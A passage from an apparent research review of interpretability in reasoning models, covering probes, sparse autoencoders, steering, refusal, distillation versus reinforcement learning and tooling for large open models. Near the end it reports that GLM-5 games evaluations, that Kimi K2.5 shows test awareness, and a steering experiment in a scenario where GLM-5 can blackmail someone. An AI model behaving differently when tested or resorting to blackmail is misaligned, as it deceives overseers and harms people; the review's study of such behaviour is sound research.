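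The team also suppressed the three most active thinking features, one at a time. The model's mathematical formatting got worse each time, and suppressing one of them made its reasoning longer and more repetitive. This shows that the features affect the model's output, but the most active features in a model that is writing mathematics may mostly handle notation. Since the model learned by imitation, the results are at best indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

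### When the answer is settled

In many chat models, the answer can be predicted from the activations before the reasoning starts. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on the last token before the reasoning in five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models. On three of four yes-or-no tasks, the probes predicted the eventual answer with an AUROC above 0.9 in all but one case. They did worse on the fourth task, logical deduction (0.69–0.88), where written reasoning helped the models most. Steering along the probe's direction often flipped the answer, and the model sometimes invented facts to support the new one, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player.

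When the team repeated the experiment on gpt-oss-20b, the probes were mostly weaker and steering had almost no effect. The model may reach its answer while it reasons, so steering it towards an early guess does little. But gpt-oss-20b is also an MoE model, which could affect the results, and Cox and colleagues say their steering method may be inadequate for reasoning models.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied the full DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b in *Reasoning Theater*. At each point in a model's reasoning about a multiple-choice question, they tried to predict its final answer in three ways: with a probe on its activations, by making the model answer immediately, and by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the text so far had committed to an answer.

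Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance. An attention probe worked well, presumably because information about the answer sits at a few tokens whose positions vary. Google DeepMind also tested this type of probe on Gemini.

On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, long before the text revealed an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the probe, the forced answer and the text monitor all started near chance and improved together. The table shows the difference in rate of improvement between the probe and the text monitor. A value near zero means that the written reasoning and the internal answer developed together.

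| Model | Recall questions | Graduate-level questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

R1's written reasoning seems to contribute much more to its answers on hard questions than on easy ones, and the contrast is smaller in gpt-oss-120b. The team calls the reasoning on easy questions performative. A more cautious reading is that the model could already have answered but may not have finished deciding. Still, stopping R1 on the easy questions once the probe was 95% confident kept 97% of its accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens, so most of the later text was unnecessary for the answer.

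The words that cue-word features respond to may still carry information. In R1's answers to the easy questions, reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up 2.0% of reasoning steps when the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% otherwise. Boppana and colleagues found no consistent order between reconsiderations and shifts in the probe's prediction. In R1, reconsiderations tended to follow a shift on the easy questions but not on the hard ones, and in gpt-oss-120b they tended to come before it.

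Models may also decide on actions early. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that linear probes could predict whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool before any visible thinking. Steering the activations at that point often made the reasoning longer, as the model either resisted the change or justified it. This is closer to what Cox and colleagues found in chat models than to their result for gpt-oss-20b, so reasoning training doesn't always move the decision into the written reasoning.

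### Refusal when a model reasons first

Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in chat models, where researchers usually measure it at the end of the prompt. That position suits chat models because whether they refuse is determined before they write "Sorry" or "Sure". In a reasoning model, refusal can be determined at any point before the final response.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested four open reasoning models on 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. Three were distilled, and only gpt-oss-20b was trained directly with reinforcement learning. They generated five reasoning traces per prompt and five responses per trace, then scored each response's compliance from 0 to 1.

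Fixing the reasoning reduced the variation in response scores in all four models, which would not happen if the decision were complete before the reasoning began. For example, if every response after one piece of reasoning scores 0 and every response after another scores 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 over all responses but zero within each piece, so the reasoning accounts for all the variation. In gpt-oss-20b, fixing the reasoning left an average standard deviation of only 0.003, although this model refused most prompts anyway.

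For 32 prompts per model where the outcome depended strongly on the reasoning, the team then regenerated the rest of the text after each sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome became gradually more certain throughout the reasoning, while in a distilled Llama, the first sentence often determined the outcome. A single direction also captured refusal less completely in the reasoning models than in chat models, and was harder to separate from the reasoning models' general abilities.

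The gradual pattern may not come from reinforcement learning for reasoning itself. OpenAI also taught gpt-oss to recall its safety policies and reason about them, then rewarded it using a judge that considered safety. The model is also larger than the distilled Llama and has a mixture-of-experts architecture. Because the study includes only one reinforcement-learned model, we can't tell which of these factors matter.

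Linear methods can still track refusal as a model reasons. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) did this with a linear probe. In models that did badly on safety tests, the refusal signal stayed high during the reasoning and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the response. In well-aligned models, it barely dropped and sometimes rose. A probe that read only the end of the prompt would miss this. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) treats refusal in reasoning models as depending on both their activations and the text they generate.

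### Which chat-model findings survive

The finding that concepts correspond to directions in activation space has held up best. SAEs produce readable features in R1, attention probes recover the answer from R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and linear probes can track refusal through the reasoning. The small-scale experiments suggest that reinforcement learning leaves most of a base model's features in place, so a feature map of a base model is a reasonable starting point for studying its reasoning version.

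Findings that depend on a fixed token position transfer less well from chat models to reasoning models. Reading refusal at the end of the prompt, steering from the first token of the response, and probing a single token for the answer all assume that the important computation happens at a known place. This is often true in a chat model, but a reasoning model can spread the computation over thousands of tokens, and its location varies with the question. Researchers who use these methods on reasoning models should therefore apply them along the whole text and repeat them over several samples of the reasoning, because two samples for the same prompt can end in different decisions.

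The effect of reinforcement learning on steering is the hardest to judge. Steering was unreliable in R1 and gpt-oss-20b, but both models also route tokens through experts, and no published experiment separates the two causes. DeepSeek has released the weights of DeepSeek-V3-Base and of R1-Zero, which it trained from that model by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on examples of written reasoning. Because the two share an architecture, running the same steering experiment on both would show how much of the unreliability comes from reinforcement learning.

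## Can distilled reasoning models stand in for reinforcement-learned ones?

A distilled reasoning model is trained to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model. DeepSeek released several small dense models trained this way on solutions written by R1. Researchers use them heavily because they write much like R1 but run on hardware that could not hold its 671 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues used one in their cue-word tests, Zhang and colleagues steered reflection in another, and three of the four models in the refusal study by Yamaguchi and colleagues were distilled. Whether such results hold for R1 or a frontier model depends on how much imitation and reinforcement learning have in common.

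### Learning from someone else's text

Distillation from written solutions works as follows:

1. A developer collects problems, mostly in mathematics and programming.
2. A strong reasoning model, the teacher, writes a full solution to each, including its hesitations and dead ends.
3. The student reads these solutions, and training raises the probability it gives to each next token. With y₁, y₂ and so on as the teacher's tokens, training minimises

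−Σ log p(yₜ | the problem, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Reinforcement learning also makes some texts more likely, but the model writes those texts itself, and a reward determines which ones to reinforce. Suppose a model would begin a solution with "Hmm, maybe there's a trick" once in 10,000 attempts. With eight attempts per problem, this opening would appear in 0.08% of problems during reinforcement learning. Distillation raises the opening's probability every time the teacher uses it.

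In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on R1's solutions to just 920 past problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition. About 15% of the solutions had wrong answers. They compared the result with three released models that other teams had trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning alone, on 8,000 to 57,000 problems. On the 2024 competition, the distilled model solved 61.2% of problems per attempt, the other three solved 50.6%, 41.9% and 27.3%, and the base model solved 16.8%. Comparing the number of training problems makes distillation look more efficient than it is, because each solution carries over some of what R1 learned in a much longer training run.

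The distilled model had also picked up R1's style. Words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" were common in both models' solutions but rare in those of the base model and the reinforcement-learned models, which mostly worked through a fixed series of steps. When Hu and colleagues prevented the distilled model from writing these words, its scores fell but remained comparable, so it had learned more than vocabulary. Still, a feature for "Wait" in a distilled model was learned by copying, and it may not be useful to a small model trained only by reward.

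In one test, distillation copied the moves in a model's reasoning more than the structure. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn each solution into a tree of intermediate steps and a record of the moves between them, such as checking or backtracking. It then scored how similar a 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning was to R1's, with 1 meaning identical. On a set of mathematics problems, distillation raised the similarity of the moves from 0.771 to 0.878, but that of the trees only from 0.715 to 0.728. The second gain is too small to mean much, because human checkers found errors in about a fifth of the trees and moves extracted for these problems. The distilled models also explored and checked more than their base models, but each solution they tried was no more likely to succeed.

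### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether these differences extend to the computation inside the models. The researchers tried to rebuild nine reasoning models from their base models. Four were distilled from R1, and four were Open-Reasoner-Zero models, trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. The ninth, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, was trained first to imitate examples of reasoning and then by reinforcement learning.

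To list the kinds of reasoning step that each model uses, the team averaged the activations over each sentence of the model's reasoning and trained an SAE on the averages, with at most three features active per sentence. Ordinary SAEs have thousands of features, but the ones the team selected had only 5 to 15, which forced each feature to cover a broad kind of step. A language model then labelled the features, giving labels such as "Algebraic Manipulation Steps" and "Answer Declarations" for the smallest Open-Reasoner-Zero model. Small SAEs also learn more stable features. Five SAEs trained on one model from different random seeds shared 93% of their features on average, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large SAEs.

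Next, the team fitted one steering vector per category in the base model:

1. They ran the reasoning model's solutions through the base model and marked each token where the base model would have written something else.
2. The SAE assigned each marked token to a category, based on the reasoning model's activations.
3. Training adjusted the category's vector, along with a small network that sets its strength, until adding the vector made the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's token.

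Finally, they combined the two models into a hybrid. The base model writes the text while the reasoning model reads along. Where the two agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. Where they disagree, the SAE picks a category from the reasoning model's activations, and the base model chooses its token with that category's vector added. The score is

gap recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model accuracy − base accuracy).

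The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and the gap recovered on average over that test and two others.

| Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's own score | Gap recovered, three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | −2% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | −3% |
| R1-Distill 14B | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 19% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 20% |
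| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 81% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 62% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 68% |
| QwQ-32B | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 20% |

The average is about 76% for the reinforcement-learned models and 8.5% for the distilled ones. The 11% in the paper's abstract also includes QwQ-32B. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps its base model already has, while distillation teaches new steps or changes existing ones.

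The three 32B rows are the strongest evidence because those models share a base model and have similar-sized gaps to close. The 1.5B rows are less closely matched because the distilled model started from a maths-specialised version of Qwen.

The contrast shrinks as models get larger. Among the distilled models, recovery rises from about zero to 20%, which the team attributes to larger base models already being able to produce more of the teacher's kinds of steps. Among the reinforcement-learned models, recovery on the two harder tests falls from around 100% at 0.5B to 50–60% at 32B, although the smallest model had only about ten points to recover. Nobody has run the experiment on a model near R1's size, so it is hard to say how much of the difference would remain at that scale.

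### What the hybrid gets from the reasoning model

The hybrid always depends on the reasoning model, which processes every token, flags each disagreement and supplies the activations that determine the category. This steering could carry enough information to dictate correct answers, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of vectors applied to a small share of tokens can't. The 32B hybrid based on Open-Reasoner-Zero steers about 12% of its tokens on MATH500, or about 60 tokens in a 500-token solution. With ten categories to choose from, these choices could carry up to 200 bits, while a numerical answer needs about ten.

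Nothing in the training would make the categories encode an answer like this. But a disagreement is still informative, because it often occurs just as the base model is about to make a mistake, and steering at that point can lead it to write something else.

Four control experiments reduce this worry but don't remove it. With the full method, two reinforcement-learned pairs recovered about 77% of the gap on two tests. Choosing the category at random lowered that to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones lowered it to below zero, so the categories and their directions both matter. Steering at random positions gave −8% for the 1.5B model and 28% for the 32B model. The controls did not include a hybrid in which a classifier on the base model's own activations decides when to steer. If that hybrid also did well, the base model would need very little from reinforcement learning.

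Style is another possible explanation for the low recovery in the distilled models. The fitted vectors have to reproduce the reasoning model's words, and a distilled model differs from its base in wording as well as in method. In the hybrid for the 14B distilled model, 82% of the steering on MATH500 went to restating the problem and 17% to "Metacognitive Markers". Teaching a base model to sound like R1 does little for its accuracy. The hybrid for the 32B reinforcement-learned model used its vectors mostly for calculation. The team acknowledges that the low recovery could come from poorly fitted vectors rather than from new reasoning steps.

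The reinforcement-learned models also come from modest research runs. They have at most 32 billion parameters, and the 32B version trained on 57,000 problems, according to Hu and colleagues. The finding that reinforcement learning reuses existing steps is therefore well supported only for short training from a base model, not for frontier developers' longer and broader runs.

### Can reward take a model beyond its base?

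A similar contrast appears in what the models can solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and that reinforcement learning changes these rates to 90% and 0%. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 11%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

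Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, in models of up to 32 billion parameters. The reinforcement-learned models led when given few attempts, and the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. To check that the base models weren't just guessing, the team read solutions to the hardest solved problems and found at least one sound solution for most of them. A base model also assigned high probability to its reinforcement-learned version's solutions, though the team tested this on only two problems.

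A model distilled from R1, by contrast, beat its base model at every k. Both this result and the hybrid experiment suggest that reinforcement learning uses abilities the base model already has, while distillation adds abilities from outside it.

Later work confirms the result for short training runs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The study attributes most of the gain from short training to better formatting and structure, and a modest part of the gain from longer training to better reasoning.

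But whether a base model can catch up when given more attempts depends on the task. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports real gains from reinforcement learning, even at 128 attempts, when pre-training had covered a task only thinly and the training problems were just beyond what the model could do. Most tests use mathematics and coding, which pre-training covers heavily. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can also extend what a model is able to solve. In *KARL* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning to search for information did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen, though the base model might still have caught up with the hundreds of attempts that Yue and colleagues allowed.

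Pass@k is also a rough measure. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) uses it as one indicator of what a base model can reach but warns against treating them as the same thing. A solution that a model finds once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who asks once, and it reveals little about what the model computes in an ordinary run.

### New knowledge or new reasoning

If distillation does extend what a model can solve, the student may have learned to reason differently, or the teacher's solutions may have contained mathematics the student didn't know. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tried to separate these explanations in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

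The researchers had the base model attempt 7,500 training problems 256 times each and dropped every problem it never solved. QwQ-32B then wrote solutions to the rest, and they trained a copy of the base model on up to four correct solutions per problem. This "reasoning-only" student was therefore trained on better reasoning for problems the base model could already sometimes solve. They compared it with DeepSeek's distilled version of the same base model, which was trained on about 800,000 of R1's responses.

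The reasoning-only student solved 68% of MATH500 problems with a single attempt, up from 60%, but the base model caught up and overtook it as the number of attempts grew, just as with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's version stayed ahead throughout. On the 2025 AIME problems, it solved 70.0% within 256 attempts, while the base model solved 56.7% and did not improve with 512. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a model can solve only when it adds new knowledge.

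The experiment doesn't quite establish this. AIME has only 30 problems, and the gap is 21 solved against 17. DeepSeek's version was trained on at least 25 times as many examples, from a different teacher. The experiment also left out problems that the base model never solved, which are the ones most likely to need an unfamiliar way of reasoning, so the reasoning-only student may have lacked both ingredients.

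Another of their experiments is more useful for judging proxies. Training the base model on its own correct solutions raised its test accuracy only from 62.6% to 63.4%, while training it on solutions from its reinforcement-learned version raised it to 74.2%, almost matching that version's 74.8%. Imitation can therefore transfer nearly all the benefit of a reinforcement learning run when teacher and student share a base model. The results also suggest that the reinforcement-learned model's solutions differ in quality from the base model's, even if the base model could eventually have produced them.

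Nobody seems to have applied the hybrid method to such a student, or to the reasoning-only one. A high recovery score for the reasoning-only student would suggest that the R1 distillations score low because they learned new knowledge, while a low score would point to the teacher's style or the kinds of reasoning steps it uses.

### Most recipes mix the two

Developers often combine distillation and reinforcement learning. Alibaba began post-training its largest Qwen3 model by fine-tuning it on solutions from QwQ-32B, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). It kept this stage short so that the model could still improve, then applied reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems. Over 170 training steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1 to 85.1. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* describes evidence for this order, in which imitation supplies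 basic skills that reinforcement learning then refines.

Qwen3-8B, the other Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B were distilled from larger Qwen3 models in two stages. They first learned to imitate the larger models' outputs. In the second stage, on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solutions, and training moves its next-token probabilities at every position towards the teacher's. If the student has just made an error and gives "Wait" a probability of 1% where the teacher gives it 30%, the student learns from that one position, whereas reinforcement learning would score only the finished solution.

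In on-policy distillation, therefore, the student model writes the text, as in reinforcement learning, and a teacher model corrects it, as in imitation learning. Alibaba chose distillation for these models because it took about a tenth of the GPU hours of the full process and gave better results. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar method for small models in a later family.

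DeepSeek-V4's training ends the same way. DeepSeek replaced its predecessor's stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks with on-policy distillation from specialist models trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model | What it imitated | Reinforcement learning on the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | nothing | yes |
| R1-Distill 32B | R1's written solutions | none |
| QwQ-32B | examples of reasoning | yes, afterwards |
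| Qwen3-235B-A22B | solutions from QwQ-32B | yes, afterwards |
| Qwen3-8B | outputs, then token probabilities, of larger Qwen3 models | none described |
| DeepSeek-V4 | token probabilities of specialist models | only on the specialists |

A paper that calls Qwen3-8B a "reasoning model" and attributes its behaviour to reinforcement learning misdescribes its training. But a purely reinforcement-learned model isn't always the better proxy. A frontier model whose training began with examples of reasoning, as Qwen3-235B-A22B's did, may resemble QwQ-32B more than Open-Reasoner-Zero. In the hybrid experiment, QwQ-32B behaved like the distilled models. Closed developers haven't published enough about their training recipes to settle which proxy is better.

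The effect of distillation probably also depends on how much the teacher differs from the student. R1 is an MoE model, and its solutions were used to train much smaller dense Llama and Qwen models from other developers. DeepSeek-V4 was distilled from specialists that were very probably built on its own base model. If so, it could already do most of what they did, and distillation may have changed it much less than it changed the Llama and Qwen models, although no one has measured this.

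### Questions a distilled proxy can answer

Distilled models are good for developing methods to study long written reasoning. Researchers can use them to check whether a probe works at every sentence, how many samples of the reasoning a steering experiment needs, or whether an SAE trained on sentences gives stable features. Distilled models suit these questions because their text looks much like R1's. Researchers can also use them to find candidates, such as a backtracking direction, for someone with more computing power to test in R1 itself, where SAEs already exist. Distilled models also provide direct evidence about other models that learned by imitation, some of which are now widely used.

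Distilled reasoning models are poor evidence about whether reinforcement-learned models rely on their written reasoning. Reinforcement learning rewards text that leads to right answers, so reasoning that helps tends to survive. Distillation trains the student to imitate every token of the teacher's text with equal weight, so the student can learn to reproduce a page of checking that its answer doesn't depend on. When a distilled model's reasoning doesn't affect its answer, imitation may be the cause. This could explain why a distilled Llama decides early whether to refuse while gpt-oss-20b decides gradually, though the two models differ in many other ways.

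Researchers also can't use distilled models to learn what a particular reward does to a model. Hu and colleagues found that one reinforcement-learned model, DAPO-32B, scored 68.0 on MATH500, below its base model's 70.1. They suspect this is because its training accepted only whole numbers as answers. A distilled model would pick up a habit from such training only if the habit showed in its teacher's text. Researchers studying reward hacking, where a model learns to satisfy the scoring rule without doing the task, need a model that was itself trained with a reward.

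Three of the reasoning models that Venhoff and colleagues studied, R1-Distill 32B, Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B and QwQ-32B, started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Because they share an architecture and pre-training, a researcher with a finding from R1-Distill 32B can repeat the experiment in the other two to check whether the finding depends on the training recipe. If it holds in all three, the recipe is unlikely to explain it. If it holds only in the two models that imitated written reasoning, it probably came from the imitated text and may be missing in a target model trained by reward alone.

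## Can frontier-class open models be studied directly?

A researcher who wants to know how DeepSeek-R1 reasons can download and study R1 itself instead of a small model that imitates its text. DeepSeek-V4, Moonshot's Kimi models and GLM-5, a 745-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Z.ai, are also available to download. Studying one of these models directly removes the gap between proxy and target if that model is the target. If the target is a closed model, these open models are still proxies, though closer ones than the usual small models.

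The obstacles are mostly practical. Boppana and colleagues probed R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and Zhao and colleagues measured how V4-Flash mixes its residual streams, but both studies needed activations for only a limited set of prompts. Training an SAE on a model this large requires far more activations.

### Three billion tokens through Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes saving residual stream activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter reasoning model that Moonshot released before K2.5 and K3. Goodfire saved activations for 3 billion tokens, which it compares to half of English Wikipedia. It estimates that tens of millions of tokens are enough for a useful SAE on a small model, but that a model this size needs billions because it represents more concepts and finer distinctions.

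Whether this is practical depends almost entirely on speed.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Time for 3 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Naive recording | 100 | 347 days |
| One node with eight GPUs | 14,000 | 60 hours |
| Ten such nodes | 140,000 | 6 hours |

The job takes about 480 GPU-hours on one node or ten. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that is roughly $1,400. Goodfire says a simpler approach would have taken the same ten nodes close to a week, or about 13,000 GPU-hours and $40,000. A university group could afford $1,400 fairly easily, but it would need Goodfire's software to do the job at that price.

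The activations took up about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11,000 bytes per token. According to Kimi, K2.5's residual stream vectors have 7,168 entries. If K2 Thinking's vectors are the same length, the uncompressed activations would take 14,336 bytes per token at two bytes per entry, or 43 terabytes in total, so compression saved about a quarter. Recording 61 layers, the number in K2.5, would take about 2,000 terabytes with compression. A team can avoid storing the activations by training the SAE while the model runs, but then it has to run the model again for every new SAE.

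Goodfire trained an SAE on the recorded activations and steered K2 Thinking's written reasoning by turning the SAE's features up or down as the model wrote. It supports this result with selected examples. Goodfire doesn't report which layer it used, how many features the SAE has, how accurately it reconstructs the activations or how often steering worked, and it doesn't mention releasing the SAE. The project shows that the standard method runs on a trillion-parameter model, but not whether the resulting features are as good as those from small models. It also doesn't establish whether K2 Thinking resists steering before an opening phrase, as R1 did in Goodfire's earlier work.

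### Why fast inference software makes recording hard

In a small model, a researcher can save activations with a hook, a short function that copies an activation as the model computes it. Large models need an inference server, software that spreads a model over many GPUs and processes many requests at once. These servers get some of their speed by rearranging the work in ways that break simple hooks. Goodfire modified an inference server called SGLang.

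A server packs tokens from unrelated texts into one long block. If three documents of 300, 500 and 200 tokens arrive together, the hook gets a table of 1,000 rows with no document boundaries, and row 650 is token 350 of the second document. The server also splits long documents into chunks. If it had already processed 4,096 tokens of the second document in an earlier chunk, row 650 would be that document's token 4,446. A researcher who loses track of these positions will attach activations to the wrong words, and the SAE will train on them without any error message.

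K2 Thinking's weights were also split across eight GPUs, each of which held a slice of every layer and computed part of the result. A hook in the middle of a layer may therefore capture only part of an activation. Goodfire recorded the complete residual stream vector just after the server had combined the MLP's partial results. A study of individual heads or experts can't always do this, because it needs values from inside the layer.

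Another trick is to record the sequence of GPU operations once and replay it, but the recording can't include a hook that runs only sometimes. Replay mainly speeds up writing new text, where the model produces one token at a time. Reading existing text is much faster because the GPUs can process many positions in parallel. Goodfire therefore had the model only read text prepared in advance, without replay.

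The remaining problem was getting the data off the GPUs without making them wait:

1. The server copies each activation into a spare area of GPU memory, which is quick, and carries on with the next batch.
2. A separate process moves the copy to the computer's main memory.
3. Another process works out which document and position each row came from, compresses the data and writes it to disk.

At 14,000 tokens per second and the vector length above, a node produces only about 200 megabytes of activations per second before compression, which modern disks can handle. A naive hook is slow because the GPUs stop for every copy.

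### Smaller experiments with public tools

Other researchers no longer have to build this themselves. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released *vLLM-Lens*, an add-on for vLLM, another widely used inference server. The add-on can record the residual stream and apply steering vectors on models spread over several machines. As a test, its developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples of role-play.

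| Model | Nvidia H100 GPUs | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 1 min 56 s | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16 | 3 min 22 s | 0.9 |
| GLM-5 | 20 | 5 min 43 s | 1.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16 | 4 min 26 s | 1.2 |

The developers report only timings, not how well the probes detected lies. The timings show that testing an existing probe on a trillion-parameter model costs about a few dollars once someone has 16 interconnected GPUs. Recording activations slowed vLLM by about 20% in a test on one GPU. The main limitation is that vLLM-Lens covers only the residual stream, so it can't show which experts ran or what a single attention head contributed.

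*Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) presents a tool that goes further inside the layer, reading and writing activations at 34 points. It supports models with several residual streams, such as DeepSeek-V4. On V4-Flash it processed over 40 times as many tokens per second as Hugging Face Transformers, the library that most interpretability code uses. Lin also compared its outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models and found errors in some of the other tools. This check matters more than the speed, because a wrong activation in a new architecture can look much like a surprising finding.

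*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) presents a similar system for using the logit lens and steering vectors on several GPUs.

Circuit analysis on short prompts may take less compute than its reputation suggests. Patching the residual stream at every layer and position of a 200-token prompt in a 61-layer model takes 12,200 runs, or 2.4 million tokens. At Goodfire's speed, one node would process them in about three minutes. Patching each head and expert would take many times longer and require software that can access them.

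### Public dictionaries

Most researchers download SAEs that others have trained on large models instead of training their own. The table gives the main details their makers have published. For three of the Qwen models, these details come from the release pages *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*, *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* and *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*. The feature count for Alibaba's own SAEs on Qwen3.5-27B comes from a machine-written article on gentic.news, and the layer for Llama 3.3 70B comes from Neuronpedia's *Fall Update*.

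| Model | Sites covered | Size and training text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, layer by layer | trained on the instruction-tuned models |
| Qwen3.5-4B | residual stream, layer 18 | about 41,000 features; 200 million tokens |
| Qwen3.5-9B | MLP output, layer 16 | 16,384 features; about 50 million tokens |
| Qwen3.5-27B | residual stream | about 81,000 features |
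| Qwen3.8-27B | all 64 layers | 40,960 features per layer; 110 million tokens of code |
| Llama 3.3 70B | residual stream, layer 50 | chat transcripts |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | two SAEs | one for general reasoning, one for mathematics |

Neuronpedia also hosts SAEs for gpt-oss-20b, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, Gemma 4 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from R1, though its list of releases doesn't give the SAEs' sizes. It lists V4-Flash but no SAE for it. No public SAE seems to exist for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3 or GLM-5 either. Most public SAEs are therefore for models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. The much larger exceptions, Llama 3.3 70B and R1, both have a single residual stream and use softmax attention in every layer.

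The text an SAE is trained on limits what it can show. Each SAE in the Qwen3.8-27B set was trained on 50 million tokens of code and then on another 60 million. The longer-trained version is the "main" release, but it reconstructs the model's written reasoning worse than the earlier one does. A researcher who picked it because it was the main release would get a poorer view of the text that makes reasoning models interesting.

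Developers may also deliberately leave features out of a public SAE dictionary. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes removing about 3.5% of the features because they represented harmful content or never activated. Safety researchers could request the full set. Goodfire also says that its SAEs capture only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a larger SAE alone probably won't fix this.

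### Direct work on GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4

There is little research on the internals of the newest large models, and most of it uses probes, steering or lenses. There seems to be no published circuit analysis of any of these models, and no published work on K3's activations.

One result suggests that studying frontier-class open models directly is worth the effort. *vLLM-Lens* (Read et al., 2026) reports that GLM-5 games evaluations, meaning that it behaves differently because it is being tested, and that Kimi K2.5 shows signs of knowing when it is in a test. The paper found neither in smaller models, so a study of only Llama 3.1 8B would have had no such behavior to probe.

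UK AISI then used GLM-5 to check a method that Anthropic applies to its own closed models. The method builds a steering vector from the difference between a model's activations on text about tests and on text about real use, then adds the vector to the model's activations to make it act as if nobody were testing it. Smith describes the experiment in detail in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news article. The team steered all layers at once in a scenario where the model can blackmail someone. For comparison, it also used vectors that should have been irrelevant, including one from a pair of sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf.

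The bookshelf vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness did. Steering towards the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail. Steering towards the top shelf led to no blackmail, and the model often remarked that it was in a test. The effects didn't always grow steadily with steering strength.

This makes a single unrelated vector a poor control. It would be better to test whether the intended vector stands out from many unrelated vectors of the same length. Routing is one possible cause of the strange results, since it made steering unreliable in Mixtral. Repeating the experiment with GLM-5's experts held fixed could test this. The UK AISI team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real awareness of evaluations, but wants more evidence before anyone relies on them.

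DeepSeek-V4-Flash is easier to run, and several people have built tools for it. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides lenses for it and seven other models, including Qwen3.5-122B, a mixture of experts. To read the activation h at layer l, a J-lens computes

softmax(W · norm(J_l h)),

where W is the unembedding and J_l is a matrix that holds the average effect of a small change at layer l on the second-to-last layer. The R-lens is a variant that changes how the gradients flow backwards. For V4-Flash, its makers froze the router and the weights that mix the residual streams, so the lens ignores the effect of a change on either.

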